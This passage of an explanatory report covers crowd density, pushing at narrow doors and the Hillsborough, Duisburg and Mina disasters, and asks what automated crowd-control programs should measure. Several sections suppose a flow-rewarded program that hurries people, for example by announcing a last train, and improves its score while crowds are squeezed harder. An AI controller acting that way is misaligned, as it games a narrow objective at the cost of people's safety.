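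The evidence from Duisburg is much thinner than that from Pamplona. It consists of two clips, lasting 102 and 25 seconds. The researchers put the width of the oscillating region at 11 metres, which by the Pamplona rule gives a period of about 8.6 seconds, so the shorter clip contains about three orbits. They could not correct the images for perspective, and they estimated the density at 8 ± 1 people per square metre from a single image in the shorter clip, marking people by hand and using shoulder width as the scale. They chose the clips because the crowd was moving violently, so the footage can't show whether the orbits began early enough to serve as a warning. A 2013 analysis that they cite had already found a regular rhythm at the Love Parade, but it described the motion as swaying in a straight line.

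Gu and colleagues did not reanalyse the footage from Mina, where the term "crowd turbulence" comes from. The people filmed there were trying to walk towards an entrance, while those in Pamplona were waiting for a ceremony. The wide range of shove sizes at Mina does not rule out a rhythm, because it does not show when the shoves happened. Helbing and colleagues themselves called the similarity to fluid turbulence "limited", since they saw no large eddies.

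One referee thought it reasonable to expect similar mechanisms in standing and slowly moving crowds. The researchers disagreed, replying that stop-and-go waves involve changes of speed along one direction, whereas the orbits involve changes of direction. They told another referee that their results had "no reason to apply" to crowds in motion. Other researchers still use the older term, turbulence, for open crowds. *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* (2026), which models people locked inside a hall, describes open crowds as becoming turbulent as density rises and treats a crowd without exits as a separate case.

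The dispute matters for automated control mainly because a program can look for a rhythm. A rhythm detector might work for people waiting at a closed gate, but nobody has shown that it would have detected anything at Mina.

In the same exchange with the referees, one referee raised the best counterexample to a fixed threshold, a 2013 experiment in which up to 600 people waited in a 10 by 10 metre enclosure, about 6 per square metre, without oscillating. The researchers accepted this and wrote that "dense crowds do not have to oscillate". They added that their own crowd stops moving when the mayor appears on the balcony just before the opening, when the square is fullest. They also could not say whether the threshold of 4 depends on the size of the square, or whether a small enough crowd would oscillate at all.

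### Can small movements give a warning?

Gu and colleagues propose that organisers monitor the oscillation frequency in live video. The oscillation is easy to detect because it starts suddenly at the threshold, while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. In Pamplona it started half an hour before the crowd reached its highest density. The method needs only ordinary footage and doesn't require software to track individuals.

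Detecting the rhythm takes time, however. The researchers calculated each frequency from three minutes of video, or about ten orbits. Ten orbits would take about 80 seconds in a space 10 metres across, and almost eight minutes in one 60 metres across if the period kept growing with the width, which nobody has checked beyond 23 metres. An alarm would also have to respond to the appearance of a rhythm, not to a particular frequency, because the frequency differs from place to place.

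Such an alarm would have gone off in Pamplona in every year for which the researchers have density measurements, though nobody was seriously hurt. It detects when people are losing control of where they stand. That is useful to know, but such loss of control is common at large events and rarely ends in deaths. Denis Bartolo, who led the research, told Physics Today that engineers would "have to work hard" to turn the alarm into something that prevents disasters.

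Crowd pressure has the same problem. In the densest minutes in Pamplona, the mean squared velocity was a few hundredths of a square metre per second squared. Taking 0.02 as a low estimate, a density of 6 people per square metre gives a crowd pressure of 6 × 0.02 = 0.12/s², six times the value at which turbulence began at Mina. The factor of six is rough because the two teams processed their videos differently. Even so, an operator using the Mina threshold in Pamplona would probably have ordered an evacuation every July.

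Bottinelli and Silverberg (2018), in *Can high-density human collective motion be forecasted by spatiotemporal fluctuations?*, looked for a warning of one wave that ran through the audience at an Oasis concert in Manchester in 2005. They had 42 seconds of usable security footage. From the 23 seconds before the wave, they measured small movements at 556 points and calculated which points tended to move together. The strongest pattern of shared movement closely matched the path the wave later took towards the stage and along the barrier.

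Predicting when the wave would come was harder. The pattern began to grow only about one second before the wave entered the frame, too late for anyone to act. It had also grown briefly twice in the preceding seconds, when about 20 people moved towards the stage and no large wave followed. Bottinelli and Silverberg found the signal in retrospect, in one clip, so they can't say how often it would be wrong. The map of likely directions may be more useful than the timing, because it could show staff which barrier a surge would hit.

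### What the density thresholds mark

People also fall in much thinner crowds. During the San Fermín festival, runners race through Pamplona's streets ahead of bulls. *Microscopic dynamics at the Running of the Bulls (San Fermín Festival)* (Cornes, Frank and Dorso, 2022) studies three videos from 2013, one of which shows more than forty people falling at the entrance to the bullring. Local densities in the videos ranged from about 0.5 to 3 people per square metre.

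Density rose before the first fall in each video, but the researchers found no clear density threshold. A runner's speed multiplied by the local density gradient was a better predictor. They measured the gradient as the difference between the number of people within a metre in front of the runner and the number within a metre behind. The danger point for this product was roughly 4, which a runner reaches at 4 metres per second with one more person behind than in front, or at 2 metres per second with two more.

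According to the curve fitted to the worst of the three videos, the chance of falling with nobody on the ground nearby was about 0.3% at a value of 2 and 5% at a value of 4. A fallen person within a metre raised that chance by at least 20 percentage points. In that video, about 40 people fell next to somebody already down, and about 10 fell with nobody down nearby.

The measure suits people who are running. A person in the square moving at 0.4 metres per second, the top of the speed scale on the Pamplona maps, would need ten more neighbours on one side than on the other to reach a value of 4. A waiting crowd would therefore hardly ever reach a limit based on this measure, just as the runners would never have reached a limit of 4 people per square metre.

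The table lists the main densities and the area over which each applies:

| People per m² | Measured over | What it marks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 | Small areas of a street | Range in the bull-run videos | More than forty people fell in one video |
| 4.0 ± 0.5 | The filmed part of the square | Start of collective oscillation in Pamplona | No serious injuries |
| 6 | Surroundings of one point | Flow at Mina drops to a third or less above this value | 363 deaths |
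| Almost 6 | The filmed part of the square | Pamplona at noon | No serious injuries |
| 8 ± 1 | One image | Orbital motion at the Love Parade | 21 deaths |
| 9 | Surroundings of one point | Densest spots in Pamplona | No serious injuries |
| 10 | Surroundings of one point | Densest spots at Mina | 363 deaths |

Some of the apparent contradictions come from comparing averages with local values, and others from differences in body size. Correcting for the pilgrims' smaller bodies lowers the Mina density from 6 to about 4.2, close to the density at which oscillations started in Pamplona. This match may be a coincidence rather than evidence of a common threshold, because one figure is local and the other is an average.

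The highest densities in Pamplona and Mina were nearly the same even before any correction, but the outcomes were completely different. Physics Today suggests that the side streets around the square relieve the pressure, whereas the Love Parade crowd was in a narrow entrance with few ways out. This is plausible, but the streets also add to the pressure, because police block two of the entrances until a few minutes before noon and people who cannot get in keep pushing towards the square.

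Echeverría Huarte, in *Analysis of how the human tide of the chupinazo in San Fermín*, calls the motion in Pamplona a benign version of what happened in Duisburg. Claudio Hernández, another physicist commenting in the article, thinks organisers could set a density threshold to prevent the oscillations, and that the shape of a space could help damp them.

In Pamplona, a limit of 4 people per square metre would reduce the noon crowd in the square, which measures about 1,000 square metres, from as many as 6,000 people to 4,000. The other 2,000 would be in the side streets, where a camera above the square might not count them. The limit would probably prevent the orbits, but four years of footage contain no evidence that it would have prevented an injury.

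A density limit is still a sensible rule for when to stop letting people in, because it keeps them out of conditions in which nobody can help them. The limit cannot show that a crowd below it is safe or that one above it is about to be crushed. Staff also have to allow for how fast the place fills. The Pamplona crowd took half an hour to go from 4 to 6 people per square metre, while the crowd on the 20-metre approach in the earlier example took 100 seconds. If a gate takes one minute to close, staff who want to stay below 4 could start closing it at 3.9 in Pamplona, but would have to start at 2.8 on the approach.

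## Can pushing raise the flow and the danger together?

A program that controls a gate or a loudspeaker can make people hurry, for instance by opening the gate late or announcing that the last train is about to leave. Many crowd managers believe that hurrying crowds get stuck, an effect they call "faster is slower". If this were always true, a program rewarded for flow would learn to keep people calm, which would protect them without anyone having planned it.

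### An arch across the door

The phrase comes from Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000), in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, who simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door 1 metre wide. Their social force model treats each person as a disc that obeys Newton's second law:

mass × acceleration = drive towards the exit + repulsion from neighbours and walls + friction

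The drive depends on a person's desired speed, the speed they would walk at if nobody were in the way:

drive = mass × (desired speed − actual speed) / 0.5 seconds

When somebody is stuck, their actual speed is zero and all of their driving force goes into pushing. An 80-kilogram person with a desired speed of 1.5 metres per second pushes with 80 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 240 newtons, roughly the weight of 24 kilograms. Desired speed in these simulations therefore measures how hard people push more than how fast they move.

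The room emptied sooner as desired speed rose to 1.5 metres per second, but took longer to empty as desired speed rose further. At those higher speeds, people arrived at the door faster than they could pass through it, and a few of them wedged together in an arch across the opening. Friction between their bodies held the arch in place until it broke, a group of people spilled out, and a new arch formed. Pushing harder squeezed the people in the arch together and increased the friction. The slowdown appeared only if the model's friction was strong enough.

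Delay can also cause more delay, because people who have to wait grow impatient and push harder. Above a desired speed of about 5 metres per second, some of the simulated people were injured and became obstacles for the rest. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek could not find suitable data from real escapes to test any of this, and asked other researchers to supply some.

### Tests at narrow doors

In *Experimental evidence of the “Faster Is Slower” effect*, Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction with 85 architecture students in a gym at the University of Navarra. They narrowed the door to 75 centimetres with foam-padded planks. In five runs, the students left as fast as they could without pushing. In seven others, they could push and jostle but not shove violently.

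The students took an average of 0.32 seconds per person to leave without pushing and 0.38 with pushing, or about 27 and 32 seconds for all 85. The first ten or so got out faster when people pushed, but after that the flow fell below that of the orderly runs. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.27 to 0.37 and 0.34 to 0.42 seconds) overlap slightly.

A counter at the door would not have shown anything alarming, because even in the slower runs about 3.5 people per metre of width passed each second, nearly three times the maximum on Weidmann's curve for walkways.

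The researchers were more concerned about the time gaps between one person getting out and the next, because people can suffocate while a door is blocked. They fitted a power law to the longer gaps and found that a gap twice as long was about 26 times rarer when nobody pushed, but only 16 times rarer when people did. The uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap too. Still, they concluded that average evacuation time might not be the best way to judge an evacuation, since it reveals little about the longest blockages.

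Pastor and colleagues (2015) found the same slowdown with about 95 people and a 69-centimetre door, with sheep entering a barn, and with grains running out of a hopper.

Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019), in *When 'push' does not come to 'shove'*, got the opposite result. In March 2017 they brought 114 students to a basketball court at the University of Melbourne and had them leave through doors between 60 and 120 centimetres wide, at three levels of rush. At the highest level the students pushed and became agitated, but they did not shove aggressively. At every door width, the more they rushed, the sooner everybody was out. People left in bursts, as they do when arches form and break, and the bursts grew larger as people pushed more.

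In the most competitive runs, density behind the door often exceeded 8 people per square metre and reached 9, as high as in the densest spots of the Pamplona square. A program rewarded for short clearance times would have scored these runs highest.

Nicolas, Bouzat and Kuperman (2016), in *Pedestrian flows through a narrow doorway*, told some participants to behave selfishly and the others politely. An earlier version of the study, *Influence of selfish and polite behaviours on a pedestrian evacuation* (2016), reports that with about 80 participants the flow rose steadily with the share of selfish ones. Flow also tended to be higher when the crowd was denser.

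### When the arch gives way

In simulations, a crowd that pushes hard enough to block a door may speed up again if it pushes harder still. Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the faster-is-slower effect*, extended the social force model to much higher pressures than anyone had tried. A conference paper by the same team, *From “faster is slower” to “faster is faster”* (Frank, Sticco and colleagues, 2017), describes simulations of 225 people leaving a room 20 metres square through a door 1.2 metres wide. Pushing harder slowed the exit as the desired speed rose from 2 to 8 metres per second, then sped it up from 8 to 20.

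The team traced the delays to blocking clusters, the smallest groups of touching people that close off the door from one side to the other. Above 8 metres per second, long blockages broke up into shorter ones. To see why, the researchers studied one person squeezing between two others who stand still. In their model, bodies compress only with the logarithm of the push, so friction grows more slowly than the push does. For the person in the middle, this gives

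time to get through ∝ ln(x) / x

where x is the crowd's push divided by a constant. The expression rises until x is about 2.7, where it equals 0.37, and then falls, to 0.23 at x = 10. Between those two points the crowd pushes nearly four times as hard, and the person gets through in less than two thirds of the time. The researchers compare this to brakes failing.

With the mass and reaction time of the 2000 model, a desired speed of 8 metres per second makes each person push with 1,280 newtons, more than one and a half times their own weight. Real people could not push this hard individually. The researchers accept that the highest desired speeds they tested are hardly realistic, but argue that many people pushing moderately can produce the same pressure at the door. With nearly 1,000 people in a larger room, the flow through the exit began to rise again at a desired speed of about 4 metres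 per second.

Their equations also leave out injuries. In the 2000 model, people were already getting hurt at about 5 metres per second, so many of those the crowd forces through the door at 8 metres per second might not survive.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Door width | Effect of more pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (simulation) | 200 | 1 m | Slower above a desired speed of 1.5 m/s |
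| Garcimartín and colleagues | 85 | 75 cm | Slower |
| Pastor and colleagues | About 95 | 69 cm | Slower |
| Haghani and colleagues | 114 | 60 to 120 cm | Faster at every width |
| Frank and colleagues (simulation) | 225 | 1.2 m | Slower from 2 to 8 m/s, then faster |

Haghani and colleagues think the instructions explain much of the disagreement between the experiments, because rushing may slow a crowd only once people shove each other openly. This is plausible but hard to check, because the Navarra group also ruled out violent shoving. The two experiments therefore differ in degree, and people interpret "within reason" differently.

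*A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics* (Üsten, Sieben and colleagues, 2026) describes the many ways researchers have made volunteers hurry. Some researchers tell them how fast to walk or how much contact to allow. Others pay those who get out first, or ask everyone to imagine queuing for their favourite artist's concert. Even with identical instructions, some participants treat the experiment as a game while others hang back, and people tend to push more as they get closer to the door.

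After reviewing the experiments, Üsten and colleagues conclude that pushing reduces flow only at doors narrower than about 80 centimetres, and only when people are very highly motivated. In an aircraft evacuation study they cite, motivated passengers got out faster through wide openings but more slowly through narrow ones. A narrow door is not enough by itself to reduce flow, though, since the Melbourne students were faster even at 60 centimetres.

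The simulations produce blockages at wider doors than the experiments do, possibly because the simulated people are discs at least half a metre across that can't turn sideways. Friction, which decides the result in the models, is also unknown and presumably depends on clothing and how people hold their arms. Haghani and colleagues suggest that the size of the crowd behind the door may matter too.

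Most exits at large venues are wider than 80 centimetres, and the experiments give little reason to expect pushing to lower the flow through exits that wide. A controller rewarded for flow would then have no reason to discourage pushing.

### What force sensors can and cannot show

Neither flow nor density measures contact force, the force that bodies, walls or barriers exert on a person. Crowd pressure, which comes from video, does not measure it either. In *Pedestrian collective motion in competitive room evacuation*, Garcimartín, Pastor and colleagues (2017) found that once people are in sustained contact, density alone no longer describes how a crowd leaves a room. In *Contact forces and dynamics of pedestrians evacuating a room*, Zuriguel, Echeverría and colleagues (2020) measured contact pressure directly while 180 soldiers left through a narrow door, with behaviour ranging from rushing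 to shoving.

A pressure sensor is usually a mat of small cells. Adding up the readings over its area gives a force in newtons, and adding up that force over time gives an impulse in newton-seconds. Very different events can produce the same impulse. For example, a 500-newton jolt lasting a fifth of a second and a gentle 10-newton lean lasting ten seconds both have an impulse of 100 newton-seconds.

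Feldmann and Adrian (2023), in *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people*, used two such mats to follow a push through a queue. They lined up five volunteers and pushed the last one in the back with a punching bag fitted with a sensor. In some trials, the person at the front faced a wall with a second sensor. The analysis covers 97 pushes.

When the five stood as close together as possible, every push moved all of them. At elbow distance this took an impulse of more than 75 newton-seconds, and at arm's length 90. The push travelled faster if it was stronger, and also if people held their arms up in front of them:

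speed with arms down = 0.012 × impulse + 1.13

speed with arms up = 0.012 × impulse + 1.93

The impulse is in newton-seconds and the speed is in metres per second. A push of 100 newton-seconds therefore travels at about 2.3 metres per second with arms down and 3.1 with arms up. At those speeds it crosses 5 metres of crowd in about two seconds, which is too fast for a controller to respond to an individual push.

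The wall sensor recorded its largest impulses when people stood at elbow distance, not when they stood closest together, and the volunteers rated elbow distance the most dangerous spacing. The researchers suspect that people at elbow distance have room to pick up speed but not enough to recover their balance. If so, slightly thinning a packed queue could make a single hard push worse, although it would still relieve steady squeezing.

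The volunteers' sense of a push's strength was a poor guide to the measured impulse, which is another reason to be careful with experiments that define pushing only by instructions. Feldmann and Adrian also warn against comparing the numbers from the wall with those from the bag, because the two sensors differ and people stayed in contact with the wall for much longer.

In *Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds*, Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes (2025) repeated the tests with rows of 20 people and groups of up to 36. Warning people of the push made no significant difference. On average, the push weakened along the row, though it sometimes got stronger, and some pushes went through all 20 people. When people stood in staggered positions, each behind the shoulders of two others, the push also spread sideways, affecting more people but moving each of them less.

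Even if a single push fades, dangerous forces may still arise at the front of a crowd. These volunteers were trying to keep their balance, not to reach a stage or a door. In a crush, many people may lean forward at once and keep leaning, which nobody tested.

A wall sensor can also miss collisions between people further inside the crowd. *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress*, published in July 2026, simulates 400 people in a closed hall and calculates wall pressure and contact load separately. Wall pressure is the average push per metre of wall. Contact load is the largest impulse that any one person receives in a collision. In the full version of the model, settings that lowered the wall pressure often raised the contact load, because people who stayed with their group or turned away from the walls collided in the middle of the hall instead.

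These numbers are not a sound basis for safety limits. The hall holds only about 0.4 people per square metre, and the model treats people as rigid discs that bounce off each other. Across the fully grouped crowds, the highest contact loads ranged from about 650 to 880 newton-seconds. For a 60-kilogram disc, 650 newton-seconds is a change in velocity of nearly 11 metres per second, about the same as for a person who runs into a wall at 5.4 metres per second and bounces back just as fast. The model also doesn't represent steady compression of the chest. It does support the conclusion that a low reading at the wall is not evidence that people in the middle are safe.

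### How much force stops a person breathing?

Even a controller with a perfect force sensor would need a threshold for dangerous force. *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush* (2011) cites a review by Fruin, the engineer quoted earlier on very dense crowds, which suggests that forces above about 1,500 newtons (roughly the weight of 150 kilograms) could be fatal. The figure comes from a handful of tests, some of them forensic work after disasters.

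The 2000 simulation used a limit that looks almost the same, 1,600 newtons per metre, but this is the total force on a person divided by the distance around their body. For discs 0.5 to 0.7 metres across, the limit is about 2,500 to 3,500 newtons in total from all sides.

The direction and duration of the force also matter. Wang, Shen and Weng (2023), in *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd*, attribute most casualties in crushes to front-to-back force. They estimate the risk using a formula from earlier experiments that combines the average load on a person with how long it lasts. Somebody may therefore survive a brief hard squeeze but die from a weaker one that lasts for minutes, a difference that a single limit in newtons doesn't account for.

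Better data will be hard to get, because no ethics board would approve compressing volunteers until they stopped breathing. Victims' injuries aren't a reliable measure of the force either. *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues, 2024) describes three men who died under a truck trailer, an overturned vehicle and a stone slab. Their bones and internal organs had little or no injury, whereas at least six of the Kolkata victims had broken ribs. *A Crowd Disaster Study* (2024), an editorial on the 2022 crush in Itaewon, Seoul, notes that there are few studies of crowd disasters and that data on injuries remain limited.

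People can die against a barrier that shows no damage, if the following two figures are roughly right. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek cite pressures of up to 4,450 newtons per metre as enough to bend steel barriers. Fruin's 1,500 newtons, spread across a body half a metre wide, come to only 3,000 newtons per metre.

### When is a faster exit also a safer one?

A faster evacuation is also safer when the time saved comes from giving people more room. Unlocking a second exit gets everyone out sooner and relieves pressure at the first. When a crowd is shoving hard at a narrow door, calming people down would shorten both the evacuation and the blockages. Speed protects people too when waiting is dangerous, as in a fire.

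Speed and safety conflict when the time saved comes from pushing or from packing people closer together. Suppose that 1,800 people are leaving the station concourse through an exit that lets out 3 people a second, which takes 600 seconds. A program announces that the last train leaves in a few minutes. People push, the flow rises by a fifth to 3.6 a second, and the concourse empties in 500 seconds. The score improves by 100 seconds, although the people nearest the exit spent most of those 500 seconds under greater pressure. The extra pressure might be worth accepting if smoke were filling the concourse, but if people are only hurrying for a train, the operator could hold its doors.

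## Can relieving one bottleneck cause a crush at the next?

People who leave the concourse sooner also reach the platforms sooner. When the exit lets out 3.6 people a second instead of 3, the platforms receive 216 people a minute instead of 180. A program scored only on how fast the concourse clears gets the same score whether or not the platforms have room.

Even without software, crowd managers have relieved one bottleneck and caused a crush at the next. People made all the decisions at Hillsborough in 1989, Duisburg in 2010 and Mina in 2015, so these disasters are evidence about the objectives crowd managers pursue and the information they have, not about AI.

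### Hillsborough, 1989

On 15 April 1989, Liverpool and Nottingham Forest were due to play a cup semi-final at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, England. *The Hillsborough Stadium Disaster* (Taylor, 1989), the interim report of the official inquiry, states that seven turnstiles served the 10,100 Liverpool supporters with standing tickets, or 1,443 people each. At the official guide's maximum of 750 people an hour per turnstile, admitting them all would have taken almost two hours without a pause. By about 2.40 pm, twenty minutes before kick-off, more than 5,000 people were jammed together outside, and the crush had slowed each turnstile to about 600 people an hour.

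Inside, fences divided the terrace, a stepped area for standing spectators, into pens. The obvious way in was a 23-metre tunnel marked "Standing", which led to pens 3 and 4 behind the goal. By 2.50 these two pens were overfull, while the pens on either side still had patches of bare concrete.

Gate C, a wide exit gate, was next to the turnstiles. At 2.48 a steward opened it, apparently to let one supporter out, and between 130 and 180 people got in before officers closed it about half a minute later. *The Operation Resolve investigation*, published in December 2025 by the IOPC, England's police watchdog, as part of a reinvestigation, says that the crush outside seemed to ease. Some officers near the gate therefore planned to open it again for a similarly short time. From where they stood, the first opening seemed to have worked, but they could not see the pens.

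Stewards opened the gate again at 2.52 and 37 seconds. According to the IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C*, entry was partly controlled at first, with mounted police guiding people in and most of the outer gates shut. Just after 2.54 one outer gate burst open, the others followed, and the crowd ran through. More than 2,000 people entered. Taylor believed the gate opened on the orders of the match commander, David Duckenfield. The IOPC confirmed that he gave an order but could not establish on whose authority the gate opened.

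About 2,000 people came through the gate in five minutes, or 400 a minute, nearly six times the rate of the seven turnstiles at their slowest. A large proportion of them headed straight for the tunnel. Taylor put the safe capacity of pens 3 and 4 at 822 and 871, a total of 1,693, which is fewer than the number who came through the gate. ITV's *How the Hillsborough disaster unfolded* (2019) gives an estimate of about 10 people per square metre in pen 3 at 3.03 pm.

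Stevens (2025) reports in *Final investigation into 97 deaths at Hillsborough stadium caps decades-long cover-up* that the death toll is now 97. Taylor found that, of the 95 people who had died by the time of his report, at least 16 and probably 21 had come in through Gate C after 2.52. Most of the dead were therefore already inside when it opened. Opening the gate relieved the people in danger outside, but the additional danger fell largely on others who had arrived earlier.

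### What would have shown the danger at Hillsborough?

At Hillsborough, every local measure improved after 2.52 pm, as more people got in per minute and the pressure outside the turnstiles fell. But the number of people in each central pen mattered more, and nobody was counting them.

The club had an electronic counter, but it gave only one total for the whole terrace. It was set to show a warning when the total reached 8,585, which is 15% below 10,100. The turnstiles recorded 7,038 people, or about 7,500 after correcting for a faulty counter, and neither figure included those who came through Gate C. The total therefore stayed below the warning level while people were dying in pen 3.

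Even a counter for each pen would have needed the right limit. The structural engineer John Cutlack told the later inquests that he estimated pen 3 held 1,296 people and should have held no more than 678, The Herald reported. The club and police had been working with a notional figure of 1,200, so the pen was 8% over their limit but 91% over Cutlack's.

Taylor wrote that by 2.52 people outside were in serious danger of death or injury and the police had no alternative to opening the gate. He called leaving the tunnel open a "blunder of the first magnitude". A few officers standing across its entrance could have sent people to the side pens, as officers had done at the previous year's semi-final. The senior officers on duty in 1989 seem not to have known about this, since the debriefing notes did not mention it.

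The opening of another exit gate, Gate A, a few minutes later supports his view. The crowd outside it was also under severe pressure. Officers formed a cordon on the inside before they opened the gate at 2.58. They steered people to the north stand, which had many empty seats, and closed the gate safely after about a minute and a half, the IOPC found. The important differences were the empty seats and the officers directing people to them.

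Part of the problem at Gate C was that officers outside did not know the side pens had space, and officers inside did not know about the crush at the turnstiles. Only those in the police control box could see both areas, through its window and on its screens, and none of them passed the information on. Five minutes passed between the first radio request to open the gates and the second opening of Gate C, which was enough time to post a cordon at the tunnel.

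An earlier change to the terrace was also meant to improve flow. In 1986, at the request of the police, the club removed most of a crush barrier near the mouth of the tunnel because spectators leaned on it and blocked the way for others. Taylor concluded that without it the people entering after 2.52 could push unchecked down pen 3 to a lower barrier, which collapsed. Others argued at the inquiry that keeping the barrier intact would only have moved the crush back into the tunnel. Taylor thought this unlikely, partly because the section that remained in pen 4 had caused no such build-up.

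### Love Parade, 2010

At Hillsborough, the dangerous place was further along the route than the bottleneck. At the Love Parade, people walked in both directions through the same place, and police tried to relieve the crowding there by holding people back on all sides.

The festival took place on 24 July 2010 in a former freight yard in Duisburg. Visitors came through a tunnel from the east or the west and met in the middle, at the foot of a ramp 26 metres wide and 130 metres long. The ramp was the main way both in and out. There was a side ramp, but hardly anybody used it. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* reconstructs the day from surveillance footage, visitors' videos and official documents.

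For the hour from 17:00, the organisers expected 90,000 people to arrive and 55,000 to leave, a total of 145,000. Even at the maximum flow on Weidmann's curve, a ramp 26 metres wide carries only about 115,000 an hour. The crowd scientist Keith Still, in an expert report that Helbing and Mukerji summarise, found the position much worse. Fences narrowed the usable width to 10.59 metres. With his safe limit of 82 people per metre per minute, that gives

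10.59 × 82 × 60 ≈ 52,100 people an hour

On this account, the disaster was foreseeable from a plan of the site. Helbing and Mukerji agree that trouble was foreseeable but doubt that the narrow section caused the deaths. The flows that afternoon were 30 to 50% lower than the organisers expected, and the videos show no significant congestion at the fences until police began to control the flow there. The queue was at the top of the ramp, where people had difficulty getting past the music trucks and into the festival area, but the deaths happened at the bottom. Still's calculation remains a good reason not to approve such a plan, but it doesn't explain why the crush happened when and where it did.

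Much of the explanation lies in three police cordons, whose purpose was to stop the inflow for about ten minutes while the queue at the top cleared. These are the times in the police report:

| Cordon | Position | Formed | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West tunnel | 15:50 | 16:20 |
| 2 | East tunnel | 15:57 | 16:16 |
| 3 | Middle of the ramp | 16:01 | 16:24 |

The queue did not clear in ten minutes, so the cordons had to stay. The crowd outside the festival's access points had become dangerous too. Around 16:00 a police officer told staff to open the western access point, and staff occasionally opened the eastern one to reduce the pressure. Each opening relieved the street but let more people press against the cordons in the tunnels. When those two cordons gave way, people from both tunnels walked onto the ramp and reached the third cordon, which was still closed. People trying to leave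 the festival were stuck on its other side.

The lower half of the ramp covers roughly 1,700 square metres. If 600 people a minute had entered it, a moderate rate for the earlier part of the afternoon, and nobody had left, density would have risen from zero to about 3.5 people per square metre in ten minutes. People probably entered faster than that, since they had been waiting behind two cordons. At 16:31 hundreds more got into the tunnel through a fence that staff had opened for an emergency vehicle. Staff did not begin to close the access points to new arrivals until 16:40. The first reports of deaths came at 17:02.

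Several measures would have looked good as the crush developed. Helbing and Mukerji estimate that the festival area never held more than about 175,000 people, well below the city's limit of 250,000. Opening the access points reduced the pressure in the streets. The most misleading reading would have come from the ramp. At 16:06, ten minutes before the crowd broke through, only a few people were between the three cordons, and a density sensor at the place where people later died would have shown almost nothing. The warning sign was the number of people waiting behind each cordon, relative to the room on the ramp and the rate at which people could leave it.

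### Mina, 2015

After the 2006 crush at Mina, Saudi Arabia replaced the Jamarat Bridge with a much larger, multi-level one with a stated capacity of 300,000 pilgrims an hour. On the morning of 24 September 2015, a crush killed pilgrims who had not yet reached the new bridge. It happened at the junction of Streets 204 and 223, which run between the pilgrims' tents.

Saudi Arabia's official figure is 769 dead. The Associated Press added up the deaths that the pilgrims' home countries announced and got more than 2,400. The Saudi government never revised its figure.

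The causes are also unclear. Saudi officials said two large groups had met at the junction, and the health minister suggested some pilgrims had ignored their timetables. Iranian officials blamed a road closure. Some reports linked a closure to a VIP convoy, which Saudi officials denied. The Saudi government announced an inquiry, but no full report comparable to Taylor's has become public, so it has not been established why the two groups were on the same street, whether a closure sent them there, or how many people were at the junction.

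A manager watching only the bridge would have had little reason to worry, because people on a larger bridge should be moving freely at low density. To notice the danger, someone would have had to measure density at the junction and compare the number of people entering each approach street with the number leaving.

Mina is weaker evidence than the other two disasters. A bridge with more capacity lets organisers send more people towards it each hour, and the streets may not have been able to take them. But nobody has shown that the streets carried more people that morning than in earlier years, or that the new bridge contributed to the crush. Still, making the bridge safer did not make the whole route safe.

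### Holding people back and releasing them in pulses

Crowd managers often protect a crowded place by holding people further back and releasing them in pulses. Staff stop the crowd at a line, wait until the space ahead has emptied, let through a group small enough to fit, and close the line again.

Suppose a station concourse holds 600 people, 6 people a second arrive at the gate, and 3 a second leave by the exit. The gate opens for one minute and closes for the next. The concourse gains 180 people while the gate is open and loses 180 while it is closed, so it never holds more than 780. The queue in the street, however, grows by an average of 180 people a minute and reaches 1,800 after ten minutes. If those people are standing on a forecourt of 300 square metres, the same size as the concourse, their density is 6 people per square metre, the same as the concourse reached when the gate stayed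 open.

The program with the 900-person limit for the hall had the same weakness. By the end of that example, it had left another 900 people in the street, where the limit did not apply.

A hold therefore gains time, which is useful if arrivals are about to fall, the waiting area is large, or somebody further away can slow the arrivals. Taylor quotes an official committee's 1924 recommendation that crowd control begin "some considerable distance from the entrance". He thought cordons a little way outside the perimeter gates, set up before the approach filled, could have prevented the crush at the turnstiles. He also thought the police should have postponed the kick-off, because people who know they won't miss anything have less reason to push.

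Waiting conditions also matter. At Duisburg some people queued for hours, probably with little food or water and few toilets. Helbing and Mukerji argue that organisers should have expected such a crowd to overcome the fences eventually.

A hold can also fail suddenly, as the outer gates at Hillsborough and the tunnel cordons at Duisburg did. Staff then can't control the size of the pulse, and everyone waiting may come at once. If the station gate gave way with 900 people on each side, the hall could end up with 1,800, or 6 per square metre. The longer people keep arriving during a hold, the more harm its failure can do. Unless the barrier is certain to hold and the waiting area is safe, staff should start releasing people, or turning new arrivals away, before the queue outgrows the free space ahead.

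### Which places does the objective have to cover?

People stopped by a closed gate have to wait somewhere, and people who leave one area usually arrive in another. An objective for a gate therefore has to cover every place where the controller can send people or make them wait. For Gate C that means the street, the space inside the gate, the tunnel and each pen. For the Duisburg cordons it means the access points, both tunnels, the ramp and the festival area.

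Each area needs its own limit, because one area can be overfull even when the total is within capacity. Government scientists' best estimate for Taylor's inquiry was that 9,734 people entered through the seven turnstiles and Gate C. This is below the terrace's official capacity of 10,100, so a program with a single limit for the whole terrace would have recorded no violation.

The list of places should extend upstream to a point where people can wait without being packed together and can still turn round, and downstream to where they can spread out, though exactly how far is partly a matter of judgement. A station operator may have no sensors or authority in the street, but leaving the street out of the objective amounts to assuming that it has unlimited room. If nobody can measure the crowd in a place, the controller should at least estimate how many people it has sent there and alert staff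 to check.

Sometimes no gate setting keeps every place within its limit. The west terrace at Hillsborough included the central pens, and the IOPC reports that it could safely hold 3,089 people on a strict reading of the 1989 safety standards. The club had sold 7,200 tickets for it. Sending people to the side pens would probably have saved lives, but the terrace could not have held every ticket holder within those limits. A program with a limit for every pen and for the street would have had to report that it had no safe option left, early enough for someone to delay the match and stop people further up the road.

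## What are crowd-control programs rewarded for?

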